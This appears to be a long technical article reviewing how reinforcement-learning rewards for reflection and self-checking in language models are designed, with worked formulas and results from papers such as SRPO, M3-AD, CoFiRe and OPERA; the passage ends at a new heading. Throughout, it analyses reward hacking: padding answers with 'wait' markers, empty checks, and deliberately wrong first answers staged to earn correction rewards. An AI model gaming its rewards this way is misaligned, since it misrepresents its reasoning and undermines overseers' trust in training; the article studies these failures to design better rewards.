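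Some of that drop reflects shorter responses. The number of these words fell from 0.75 to 0.21 per 1,000 characters, which implies that the responses shrank by roughly 70%. These figures don't measure how many checks disappeared along with the wording. The developers also exempted mathematics and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode, where visible checking is part of the intended output.

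The planted-mistake test from earlier would help here too. If a model corrects fewer planted mistakes after training with a keyword penalty, it has lost useful checks.

### Paying only for right answers

A correctness gate gives an added reward only to the extent that the final answer is correct. ARLCP uses one for its penalties, and Deng and colleagues use one in their refined length reward. Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a training run that went wrong without one.

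Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. The main reward was F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma also added a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supported and subtracted penalties for searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. None of these terms rewarded reflection, but like a marker bonus, they let the model gain points without answering correctly.

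At step 500, the model's answers matched the reference exactly on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of the answers drew on the retrieved text. The run broke down at step 1,302 as the model's answers became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416.

The guide is inconsistent about how the model earned its points. Verma writes that it learned to "search a lot", but the table for the same run shows about one query per question at step 1,000. The table fits the reward better, because the reward deducted points for each search.

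Verma then changed the reward to

reward = F1 + g × (added terms), where g = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

The sigmoid function is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The value of g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A completely wrong answer therefore earns no reward for citing its sources, however well it cites them.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to a yes-or-no one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it never computes the reward's derivative. The smooth gate does give partial credit for partly right answers. In mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong, g would take only the values 0 and 0.73, and the sigmoid would just make the added terms smaller.

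When an answer is wrong, the gate also multiplies the penalties, which are three of the four added terms, by 0. A wrong answer with 20 repeated searches therefore scores no worse than one with a single search. In later advice on agents that use websites, Verma keeps penalties for repetition and unsafe actions outside the gate. A developer who rewards reflection could likewise gate the bonus for checks but apply any penalty for repeated checks to every answer.

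The gate's effect is less certain than the account of the collapse suggests. Verma writes that the gate ended the reward hacking. But when Verma removed only the gate from the final set-up, which also included a technique to maintain exploration, training did not collapse, though the results were worse. The measurements are also unreliable. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not reconcile them. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. All of this evidence comes from one practitioner's work with one kind of agent.

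### Stronger evidence for the gate

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using a main reward for correctness and an extra reward for an easier property, such as brevity. When they simply added the two rewards, the models usually gave up correctness for the extra reward.

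One example problem is to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A Qwen3-1.7B model trained on correctness alone finds the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. A model trained with an added reward for answers under 200 tokens writes only an incorrect final answer, 1, in eight tokens. When only correct answers earn the brevity reward, the model writes a short calculation and gets 4.

Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B got at least one of four attempts right 22.0% of the time with the added rewards and 58.1% of the time with the gate. The gated model's answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Reducing the weight of the extra reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. This is further evidence against assuming that a small bonus is harmless.

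They also prove a version of the result for a simplified model with a choice between two habits. The easy habit always earns the extra reward. The hard habit aims at a right answer, and sometimes fails. Let η be the chance that a response earns both rewards at once, ρ the hard habit's success rate in the remaining cases, and v the value of a single reward. If both rewards have equal weight, the easy habit's expected lead is

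(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × v

If no response can earn both rewards and the hard habit succeeds 90% of the time, the easy habit earns 0.1v more on average. Li and colleagues prove that average GRPO updates then move the model towards the easy habit, even if it initially prefers the hard one.

Reflection markers fit this account less well than brevity does. A model can't work out a difficult remainder if it answers in eight tokens, but it can always add ten "waits" after working one out. Nearly every response could earn both rewards, so η is close to 1 and the lead is close to 0. A marker bonus therefore pulls the model towards padded right answers more than towards wrong ones. The gate doesn't counteract this, because it gives right answers a higher reward when they have the extra property. That is a good rule for brevity but a poor one for the number of "waits".

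### What the gate leaves in place

The invented groups from the earlier GRPO calculation show where the correctness gate affects rewards. The bonus is again 0.05 per marker, but only correct answers receive it.

| Group | Markers in each answer | Advantages without the gate | Advantages with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 0, 1, 2, 5 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 |
| Two right, two wrong | right: 0, 1; wrong: 2, 5 | +0.93, +1.05, −1.17, −0.82 | +0.95, +1.05, −1.00, −1.00 |
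| All wrong | 0, 1, 2, 5 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the mixed group, the wrong answer with five markers no longer earns more reward than the one with two. In the all-wrong group, the model no longer learns to write markers. But when every answer is right, they all pass the gate, so it changes nothing.

*ExTra* (2026) derives the same pattern for a gated bonus that rewards unusual solutions. The bonus is the only source of advantage when all answers are right and has no effect when all are wrong. *ExTra* adds it after GRPO's division, so a small weight stays small. Learning from all-right groups can be useful when the bonus rewards unusual solutions, because the model may discover a new way to solve a problem it has already mastered. A bonus for markers rewards the model for continuing to add them to solutions that already work.

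The gate therefore becomes less effective against inflation as the model improves and more groups contain only correct answers. Inflation could be small early in a run and grow later, when accuracy is highest.

At the other extreme, a model with a success rate of 2% gets all eight answers wrong in 85% of groups. With a gate, it learns nothing from these groups, just as with an outcome reward alone. The gate removes the signal that a marker reward would provide there, which was one of the original reasons for using one. Verma warns that a gate can't solve this problem, and suggests fine-tuning on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

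*VeriGate* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses a learned model to score individual reasoning steps, but only when the correctness reward provides no learning signal. The step scores and the correctness reward rose together during training, which the researchers take as a sign that the method resists reward hacking. In a comparison run that used the step scores throughout, a neatly structured response with a basic reasoning error received a high score. Whatever its merits for scoring steps, the method would be a bad template for a keyword counter, because it would turn on the marker reward only in the groups where correctness can't restrain it.

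Adding DAPO's filter, set to compare correctness, would also remove the groups in which every answer is right. That would leave only the slight preference for markers among right answers in mixed groups, which is 0.10 in the table and shrinks as the bonus is given less weight.

Another option is to combine the gate with a cap. If a right answer earns 0.05 for its first marker and nothing for the rest, the all-right group receives rewards of 1.00, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.05. The answer without a marker gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. Training still pushes the model to write a marker, but only one, because the rewards are equal once every answer has one. That marker can still be empty, because "Wait, yes, it's 41" earns the full bonus even if the model hasn't recounted anything.

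## What happens when a check is paid only if it changes the answer?

A correctness gate depends only on the final answer, so "Wait, yes, it's 41" earns the bonus whenever 41 is right. A developer can also grade the model's answer before the check, which shows whether a right answer stayed right, a wrong one became right, a wrong one stayed wrong, or a right one became wrong. An empty check never corrects an answer, so the developer can discourage empty checks by rewarding corrections more. But this also gives the model an incentive to start with a wrong answer, because a right one leaves nothing to correct.

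The program has to find the answers from before and after the check to compare them. Most of the methods below make the model write two separate answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) works with ordinary reasoning instead. It compares the first candidate answer with the known solution and uses the result as an easily computed sign of whether the reflection that followed helped. This misses any mistake the model catches before writing an answer.

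### A separate reward for each case

*SRPO*, the June 2025 method that rewards reflection tags, trains models to answer questions about images. The model writes a first solution, a reflection between tags and a second solution. It earns 0.5 for the correct overall format, 0.5 if the first answer is right, and 0.25 for correctly formatted reflection tags. An effect term depends on what happened to the answer after the reflection. A length term, which the table omits, adds at most 0.1.

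| First answer | Second answer | Format | First answer right | Tags | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.50 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

Each of the four totals equals 0.75, plus 0.25 if the first answer is right, plus 0.50 if the second is right. A right second answer adds 0.50 whether or not the first was right, so the reward gives no special credit for a correction.

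A model can still earn a large reward for an empty check. If it answers correctly and stops, it receives 1.00. If it also adds a tagged reflection containing "this is correct" and repeats its answer, it receives 1.50. The extra 0.50 equals the reward for getting the first answer right.

A real check earns the same 0.50 after a right answer, unless it introduces a mistake. After a wrong answer, an empty check earns only 0.25 for its tags, while a real one earns another 0.50 if it repairs the error. The real check earns more on average under the same condition as with an outcome reward, so the break-even point in the earlier example stays at a success rate of about 94%.

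The reward for the first answer removes the incentive to make a mistake on purpose. Without this reward, a right answer that stays right would earn 1.00 and a corrected one 1.25, so a model that knew the right answer could gain 0.25 by writing a wrong one first and then correcting it. If the correction succeeded with probability q, this strategy would earn 0.75 + 0.5q on average, which is more than 1.00 whenever q is above one half. With the first-answer reward, being right from the start earns 0.25 more than a successful correction.

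*ReCrit* (2026) trains models to criticise scientific solutions. It also uses four cases but weights them differently. Correcting a wrong answer earns the largest reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gets the largest penalty. Wrong answers that stay wrong get only a small penalty, because they mostly reflect the limits of the model's ability. *ReCrit* argues that unequal weights are essential, because rewarding only final correctness can't encourage corrections without also encouraging needless changes. But if the same reward also trained the first solution, a corrected error would earn a larger reward than a solution that was right throughout.

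The length term in *SRPO* deserves more attention than its weight of 0.1 suggests. With F as the length of the first solution and L as the length of the whole response, the term is

0.1 × exp(−4 × |L − 2F| / F)

The length reward is highest when the reflection and second solution together are as long as the first solution. For a first solution of 200 tokens, a 400-token response earns the full 0.1, while a 220-token response earns 0.003. When every rollout in a group has two right answers, only the length reward varies, and GRPO cancels its weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The model can then gain by padding a short check, for instance by copying out its first solution. The trained models wrote longer responses than models trained with plain GRPO. The paper attributes the extra length to their training in reflection, but the length reward could also have caused it.

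### What the ablation measures

*SRPO* reports these averages over five sets of image questions for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 53.5 |
| Without the length term | 53.1 |
| Without the effect term | 52.0 |
| Without fine-tuning on example reflections | 51.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 49.8 |
| No further training | 44.4 |

Without the effect term, the full method loses 1.5 points of its 3.7-point lead over plain GRPO. But the effect term is the only part of the reward that depends on whether the second answer is correct, so the ablation compares rewarding a correct second answer with not rewarding it. To test whether grading the change in the answer helps, the researchers would have needed to replace the effect term with a flat 0.50 for a correct second answer.

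Another comparison suggests that a reward for the change does little on its own. The team used GRPO to train a model to write two reasoning blocks, and added a reward, modelled on the effect term, for how the second block related to the first. The average rose only from 49.8 to 50.3. The full method also used about 10,000 example reflections, written by a stronger model that could see the right answers. About 70% of the first answers in those examples were wrong. The fine-tuning formula covers the first answers as well as the reflections, so the model may have learned some of the mistakes along with the corrections.

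None of these results measures how many reflections were empty, and a model could have reached 53.5 with many empty reflections or none. The paper argues that its reward discourages empty reflections because it depends on a reflection's usefulness rather than its presence, but the 0.25 for tags is given for presence.

### Charging for checks that change nothing

*M3-AD* (2026), from March 2026, closes the loophole for empty checks. It trains models to inspect photographs of industrial products and decide whether they show a defect. The model can add a reflection or leave it out, and the reflection reward is:

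| What the reflection does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Turns a wrong answer into a right one | +1.0 |
| Leaves a right answer right | −0.5 |
| Leaves a wrong answer wrong | −0.5 |
| Turns a right answer into a wrong one | −1.0 |
| No reflection | 0 |

An empty check always costs 0.5 under this scheme. A real check is worth the cost only if the first answer is likely enough to be wrong. Let e be that probability, c the chance that the check repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The average reward for checking is

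−0.5 + 1.5ec − 0.5(1 − e)b

which is positive when e is greater than (1 + b) / (3c + b).

| Repairs wrong answers (c) | Spoils right answers (b) | Checking pays when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 80% | 5% | 43% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 40% | 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 2% | Never |

The model also earns a separate reward for a correct final answer, which strengthens the incentive to check. If both rewards had the same weight, a perfect check would raise the model's expected reward when the chance of error is above 20%. For the weakest check in the table, the chance of error would have to be above 68%.

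The researchers compared this scheme with three others. All four gave +1 for a correction.

| Scheme | Check that changes nothing useful | Spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | +0.5 | 0 |
| (b) | +0.5 | −1 |
| (c) | 0 | −1 |
| (d), the final choice | −0.5 | −1 |

The first three tended to produce redundant or ineffective reflections, while (d) curbed them and gave more robust results. This is some of the most direct evidence that the penalty for a useless check matters, and it suggests that giving such checks no reward, as in (c), may not be enough to stop them.

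The effect on accuracy is less clear. When the team added the reflection reward to training for its 4-billion-parameter model, the change depended heavily on which other rewards were present:

| Other rewards | Accuracy without reflection reward | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 74.3% |
| Consistency | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy and consistency | 76.1% | 80.3% |

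The "consistency" reward checks that the output has the required fields and that they fit together. The paper concludes that the three rewards complement one another. That may be true, but swings from −3.4 to +4.2 points could also mean that results vary a lot from run to run.

### The cost of punishing sound checks

The penalty also applies to useful checks, because confirming a right answer doesn't change it. Suppose a model's first answers are wrong 10% of the time and its checks are perfect. Always checking would raise its accuracy from 90% to 100%. Yet *M3-AD*'s reflection reward would average −0.35 per check, and adding an equally weighted reward for final accuracy would raise that only to −0.25. The model would learn to stop checking and leave its errors uncorrected. On a production line, a missed defect could cost far more than a few extra lines of text.

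In mathematical reasoning, this reward would also penalize most of the rechecks that Long and colleagues studied, although rechecking raised accuracy overall.

A smaller penalty for useless checks would allow more checks. If a correction earns a reward of 1 and a useless check gets a penalty of k, a perfect check has an expected reward of zero at an error rate of k / (1 + k), ignoring other rewards. A developer who wants the model to check whenever the chance of error is above 10% would set k to about 0.11.

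But this calculation can fail under GRPO. When every answer in a group is right, k cancels just as λ did, so a penalty of 0.01 discourages checking as strongly as a penalty of 0.5. On questions the model has mastered, this reverses marker inflation but removes sound checks along with empty ones.

### How much is a right first answer worth?

Rewards for corrections can also weaken a model's incentive to get its first answer right, even if it never makes an error on purpose. In October 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues explained this with a short derivation in *Confident First, Reflective Second*. They call the problem "confidence erosion", where confidence means how often the first answer is right, not how sure the model claims to be.

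Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, ρ the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs, and δ the share of right ones that it breaks. Right final answers come from right first answers that survive and wrong ones that the model repairs, so

final accuracy = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

Under an outcome reward, a right first answer is therefore worth only 1 − ρ − δ, because the model might have repaired a wrong answer anyway and might still break a right one.

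Now suppose the reward pays only for improvement, which is final accuracy minus first-answer accuracy:

improvement = ρ − (ρ + δ)a

A right first answer is now worth −(ρ + δ), so the model earns more when its first answers are worse.

With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, a model whose first answers are right 60% of the time reaches a final accuracy of 70%. If its first-answer accuracy rises to 70%, its final accuracy rises only to 75%, and the improvement from reflection shrinks from 10 points to 5. The improvement would be largest, at 40 points, for a model that always got its first answer wrong, though its final accuracy would be only 40%.

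The same calculation works for the other rewards in this section. The values below use ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. The rewards have different scales, so the signs of the values are more informative than their sizes.

| Reward | Value of a right first answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 − ρ − δ | +0.50 |
| Outcome, plus 0.5 for each correction | 1 − 1.5ρ − δ | +0.30 |
| Improvement only | −(ρ + δ) | −0.50 |
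| *SRPO* | 0.75 − 0.5(ρ + δ) | +0.50 |
| *SRPO* without its first-answer reward | 0.25 − 0.5(ρ + δ) | 0 |
| *M3-AD*'s reflection reward, if the model always reflects | −1.5ρ − 0.5δ | −0.65 |

*SRPO*'s value stays positive even if reflection repairs every error, because the first answer is also rewarded. *M3-AD* lacks this protection. Its task also makes an error easy to stage, because the model can call a defective product normal and then change its verdict. This would earn 1 point more than giving the right verdict at once without a reflection. *M3-AD* reports that accuracy rose between the first and final answers, but deliberate first errors would produce that pattern too.

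The derivation assumes that ρ and δ stay fixed as a changes, but a model that stops making easy mistakes is left with harder ones, which it may repair less often. In this example, an outcome reward still favours right first answers, though less strongly, so the formula predicts slower progress but not necessarily a decline.

### Training a model to look at a video again

Lin and colleagues tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about videos. The model receives a coarse preview of the whole video and up to eight sharper frames, then gives an answer. It then chooses whether to accept that answer, look at the same frames again or retrieve more. During training it always writes a second answer, so the researchers can grade both.

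All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model. The baseline, which the team calls Outcome RL, rewarded a right final answer and added a bonus of unstated size for each correction. It is therefore not a pure outcome reward, and the bonus further lowers the value of a right first answer. The team calls its own method CoFiRe.

| Test set | Stage | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome RL | CoFiRe |
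|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | First answer | 60.4% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
| | Final answer | 60.1% | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| MLVU | First answer | 65.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| | Final answer | 65.5% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| LongVideoBench | First answer | 58.3% | 57.9% | 62.3% |
| | Final answer | 57.6% | 61.2% | 65.2% |

Under Outcome RL, final answers improved on all three sets, while first answers stayed the same or became slightly worse. "Erosion" overstates a change of at most 0.4 points, but up to 1,000 steps of training did not improve first answers, and CoFiRe shows that they could have improved. CoFiRe also gained less from reflection than Outcome RL on every set, so a developer who chose between the two models by that gain would have picked the less accurate one.

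CoFiRe assigns credit separately to the first answer and the text that follows it. The text of the first answer gets an advantage based only on whether that answer is right. The later text gets +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1.5 for breaking a right one and −0.2 for replacing one wrong answer with another. The only penalty for confirming an answer is at most 0.05 for the effort of checking, so CoFiRe penalizes sound checks much less than *M3-AD* does.

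Separate credit isn't enough, because both answers come from the same model and training for one can change the other. Lin and colleagues therefore added three protections:

- an accuracy floor, which gives first answers more weight in training if their accuracy falls more than 10 points below a reference model's;
- anchoring, which trains the model to repeat the reference model's answers where they were right;
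- gradient protection, which removes the part of an update for reflection that conflicts with the update for first answers.

They added the parts one after another and tested each version on Video-MME:

| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome RL | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Adding separate credit | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Adding anchoring | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Adding the floor, a limit on drift, and the rewards for corrections and breaks | 62.0% | 62.3% |
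| Adding gradient protection | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Adding a looser limit on drift in later text and more practice on questions the reference model got wrong | 64.2% | 64.5% |

Separate credit, which directly addresses the problem in the derivation, accounts for 0.7 of the 3.9 points gained on first answers. Each row comes from a single run, so a difference that small could be noise. The floor alone changed first-answer accuracy by 0.1 points, perhaps because it was too low to apply often. Anchoring had a larger effect, but it also teaches the model known correct answers, which could help even a model that never reflects. Training a model only to give good first answers would have shown how much of the gain depended on reflection.

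Right first answers do seem to be discounted when the model searches for more evidence. CoFiRe ran one round of retrieval on 424 of the Video-MME questions. The model's first answers were right 49.8% of the time, and the retrieval repaired 56 wrong answers and broke 47 right ones. That gives ρ ≈ 0.26 and δ ≈ 0.22, so a right first answer was worth about 0.51 under an outcome reward. When the model only looked at the same frames again, it repaired 6.2% of its errors, so the discount from repairs was much smaller.

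One of the 47 broken answers shows how a real check can do harm. The model correctly answered that a traveller had covered 3,224 miles, but reported low confidence and retrieved more frames. One frame showed "254,000 miles", the length of the American rail network in 1916. The figure matched another option word for word, so the model switched to it. The model had read the figure correctly but wrongly applied it to the traveller's journey.

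A heavier penalty for such mistakes didn't help. When Lin and colleagues raised it from 1.5 to 2, the model sent a third fewer questions to retrieval, and final accuracy fell. Still larger penalties almost stopped retrieval. The model also can't easily tell when a check is worthwhile. If one of its first answers is right and another is wrong, it reports higher confidence in the right one only about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). A scheme like *M3-AD*'s requires the model to know when its chance of error is above the threshold.

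### Deliberate first errors

Abbasloo and Cheng report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (November 2026) that they saw deliberate first errors in their own runs, writing that the exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They give no figures for those runs, so their account shows that a model can learn the trick but not how often or how quickly.

The Self-Disagreement method trains a model to defend right answers and give up wrong ones. The model first answers a question. In a separate context, it then argues against that answer without seeing the correct solution, and may propose another. Finally, it judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. Training applies only to the answers and the judgment, so the model gains nothing by arguing badly.

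The reward gives 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It subtracts 0.5 if the model abandons a right answer or rejects a right challenge and ends up wrong. If the first answer and the opposing one are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 instead of 1, because the model has to work it out afresh. With a correct ruling, a right final answer therefore leads to these totals:

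| First answer | Opposing answer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 |

A deliberate error can get at most the same reward as an honest answer here, again because of the first-answer reward. Without it, a right first answer would lead to only 1.4, and a model could get 1 more by starting with an error that its opponent failed to fix.

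Abbasloo and Cheng ran several checks for deliberately wrong first answers. First-answer accuracy didn't fall when they compared the models at the same training steps. On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first answers averaged 55.6% after Self-Disagreement training, compared with 53.3% before training and 54.1% after training for accuracy alone. The comparison with accuracy-only training is the most useful, because ordinary improvement could hide some deliberate errors in a comparison with the untrained model. The prompt for the first answer doesn't mention that a challenge will follow, so a model that had learned to err on purpose would probably do so in these tests too.

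They also checked whether the model was just copying its final answers from its opponent. A model trained on the same exchange but rewarded only for the first answer repeated the opponent's answer 69.3% of the time. Rewarding correct rulings lowered the rate to between 39.3% and 41.9%. Without the ruling, it was 70.5%. Fewer than 2% of Self-Disagreement's answers had formatting failures, so malformed output wasn't a source of reward.

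As Abbasloo and Cheng point out, a model that stubbornly keeps its answers would pass all of these checks. Their model did become more stubborn. In tests against 17 opponents, it kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. But when its answer was wrong and the challenge was right, it ended with the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Final accuracy still rose by 12.3 points in these tests, but the gain would have been smaller if more cases had paired a wrong first answer with a right challenge.

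The same paper includes a rival method, SCoRe (2024), with a much stronger incentive for deliberate errors. In SCoRe, the model answers twice. In the second stage of training, each right answer earns 1, and the second attempt earns a bonus of 10 × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting an error therefore earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. The first stage is meant to prevent abuse by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's.

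In Abbasloo and Cheng's version, SCoRe didn't ruin the first answers. On Qwen3-8B, first answers averaged 55.3%, almost the same as with Self-Disagreement. On Gemma-2 9B, they averaged 32.9%, compared with 36.9% for Self-Disagreement, and varied widely between seeds. The bonus could have caused the gap on Gemma, but so could the first stage, which took up half of the training and was designed not to change first answers. More formatting failures on first attempts may also have contributed.

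SCoRe can also fail in the opposite direction. According to *PAG* (2025), a model that always has to write a second attempt may learn to copy the first with superficial changes, which makes the check empty. In *PAG*, the model judges its first attempt and writes another only if it decides the first was wrong, so the result depends on how good its judgement is.

Another solution is to stop the correction reward from training the first answer. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces charts, does this in its first stage. The model writes one first attempt and then several revisions of it, and training updates the model only on the revisions. This stage can't reinforce a deliberate error in the first attempt, because the reward doesn't apply to that text. The same weights produce both the first attempt and the revisions, so these updates could still change later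 first attempts, which is the drift that Lin and colleagues try to limit.

Sharing the first attempt also removes the difference between rewarding improvement and rewarding the result. Every revision in the group starts from the same r₁, so subtracting it lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. If two of four revisions correct a wrong answer, their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1 under either reward. If the shared answer was right and all four revisions keep it, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, whether it recalculated the answer or only repeated it.

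## Can each check be paid for what it adds or for being right?

A reward for corrections gives little or no credit to a valid check that confirms a right answer, and *M3-AD* penalizes such a check. Developers have therefore tried other ways to decide which checks deserve credit. They measure whether a check makes a good answer more likely, test whether its verdict is correct, or ask a judge whether it was useful.

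### Credit for making a good answer more likely

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. If a developer has a good reference answer, a program can compare the probability the model assigns to that answer before and after a check. The difference estimates what the check added. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a reward on this idea in *OPERA* for creative writing, where no program can mark the result right or wrong.

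OPERA splits the model's reasoning into steps. After step j it computes log P_j, the log-probability of the reference answer given the prompt and the reasoning so far. (Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean a more likely text.) A step counts as productive if it meets two conditions:

- it contains a reflection keyword, such as "wait", "but" or "let me think";
- log P_j is higher than log P_(j−1).

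With R as the number of productive steps, the reflection reward is

tanh(R / 2)

The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then flattens just below 1. The first productive step adds 0.46 to the reward, the second 0.30, the third 0.14 and the fourth 0.06.

Suppose a prompt asks for a thief's letter of apology, and the reference letter has a log-probability of −120 (an invented number) before any reasoning.

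| Step | Text | log P afterwards | Keyword | Productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thief should sound ashamed. | −112 | No | No |
| 2 | Wait, this has to be a letter, not a story. | −105 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | But a poem might be more striking. | −109 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Let me think. No, it has to be a letter. | −105 | Yes | Yes |

Two steps are productive, so the reward is tanh(1), or 0.76. Step 1 helped the most but added nothing to the reward. Steps 3 and 4 together left the log-probability where it was after step 2, but they raised the reward from 0.46 to 0.76.

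That detour is a small-scale version of a deliberate first error. OPERA subtracts nothing when a step makes the reference less likely, so the model can gain reward by raising a bad idea and then rejecting it. Jiang and colleagues count increases instead of adding up their sizes to stop the model from exploiting chance fluctuations. But if meaningless keyword steps moved the log-probability up and down at random, about half of them would still count as productive. If the reward were the sum of the changes over all keyword steps, including decreases, the detour would earn exactly zero.

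### Leaks, restatements and the keyword

The model never sees the reference answer during training, so it can't copy it. It can still write reasoning that makes the reference easier to predict. In a writing task, for example, it might draft an opening line or repeat names from the prompt without reconsidering anything.

Restating the answer would probably work even better when the answer is short. If "the answer is 41" has raised the probability of 41 to 95%, "Wait, yes, it's 41" might raise it to 97%, and under OPERA's rule any rise counts. Requiring a minimum rise would block many such steps. OPERA avoids this problem by using a plain outcome reward for the mathematics problems in its training set, but its reflection reward would be vulnerable if applied to short answers. The paper doesn't test whether leaked or restated answers earn credit.

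Jiang and colleagues require a keyword because they want to reward only reflection, and ordinary progress also makes the reference more likely. But the keyword doesn't separate the two. Step 1 in the example would have been productive if it had read "Wait, the thief should sound ashamed." The model can therefore earn the reward by adding keywords to useful steps it would have written anyway. This same change of wording makes marker counts hard to interpret. The model also starts with plenty of keywords to reinforce, because the prompt used to produce OPERA's fine-tuning examples includes an instruction to use "wait", "maybe" and "let me" frequently.

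At least the flattening limits how far this can go. OPERA's total reward is

0.3 × rank + 0.7 × tanh(R / 2)

where rank is the share of the other rollouts in the group that make the reference less likely than this one does, judged on the reasoning and final text together. Ranks differ within almost any group, so GRPO can't magnify a tiny difference in the reflection term the way it does when every answer is correct. With 16 rollouts, as in OPERA, moving up one place is worth 0.02, while going from four productive steps to ten is worth 0.025. The first productive step is another matter. It is worth 0.32, which is more than the 0.30 for going from last place to first.

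The results show why the rank term is needed. These are scores for Qwen3-8B on four sets of writing tasks, all graded by language models:

| Training | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Plus rank reward | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Plus reflection reward | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
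| Plus both | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |

With the reflection reward alone, the model ended up worse than it started on two of the four sets. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it learned to look as if it was reasoning. Adding the reflection reward to the rank reward helped on three sets, by 8.2, 1.6 and 1.0 points. The largest gain is on a set where the reported spread of each score is about 10 points, so the evidence for the reflection reward is weak. On all four sets, the full method beat a version in which a language model graded each text against a list of criteria.

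OPERA needs no judge, but it needs a reference answer for every prompt and has to score that reference again after every step. For 16 rollouts of 40 steps each, that is 640 scorings per prompt. Each scoring takes less compute than generating a text of the same length, because the model only reads the reference.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

A related measure drops both the keyword and the reference. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after k tokens and compute p_k, the probability that it would now give the answer it eventually gave. With p_T as the probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

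CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.69. If the model is 90% sure of its answer throughout and reaches 95% only at the end, CIR is about 0.005, so the reasoning hardly mattered. If the model is 10% sure for the first two-thirds of the reasoning and then jumps to 95%, CIR is about 0.29.

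Yu and colleagues also measure sufficiency. A program first deletes the original answer from the reasoning to prevent leaks, but it looks only for exact matches, so it would delete "41" and miss "forty-one". A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the reasoning and gives an answer, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answers are right.

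The team first trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward alone on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. So an outcome reward can leave a model writing reasoning that its answers don't need, even without a reward for reflection.

Yu and colleagues then used the two measures as rewards on top of the outcome reward. They report that accuracy matched outcome-only training, while the reasoning became more causally important and more sufficient. A developer can therefore train on such a measure directly, without first collecting expert examples.

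This reward applies to the reasoning as a whole. Text written after the answer has settled lowers CIR. In the example above, stopping right after the jump would raise it from 0.29 to about 0.43. The reward therefore discourages empty checks at the end of an answer, but it discourages sound confirmations just as much. Text written before the jump raises CIR. If the model stalled until 90% of its reasoning was over, for example by opening with a wrong answer, CIR would be 0.39. These exploits follow from the formula and may not have appeared in the paper's training runs.

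### Paying for the right verdict

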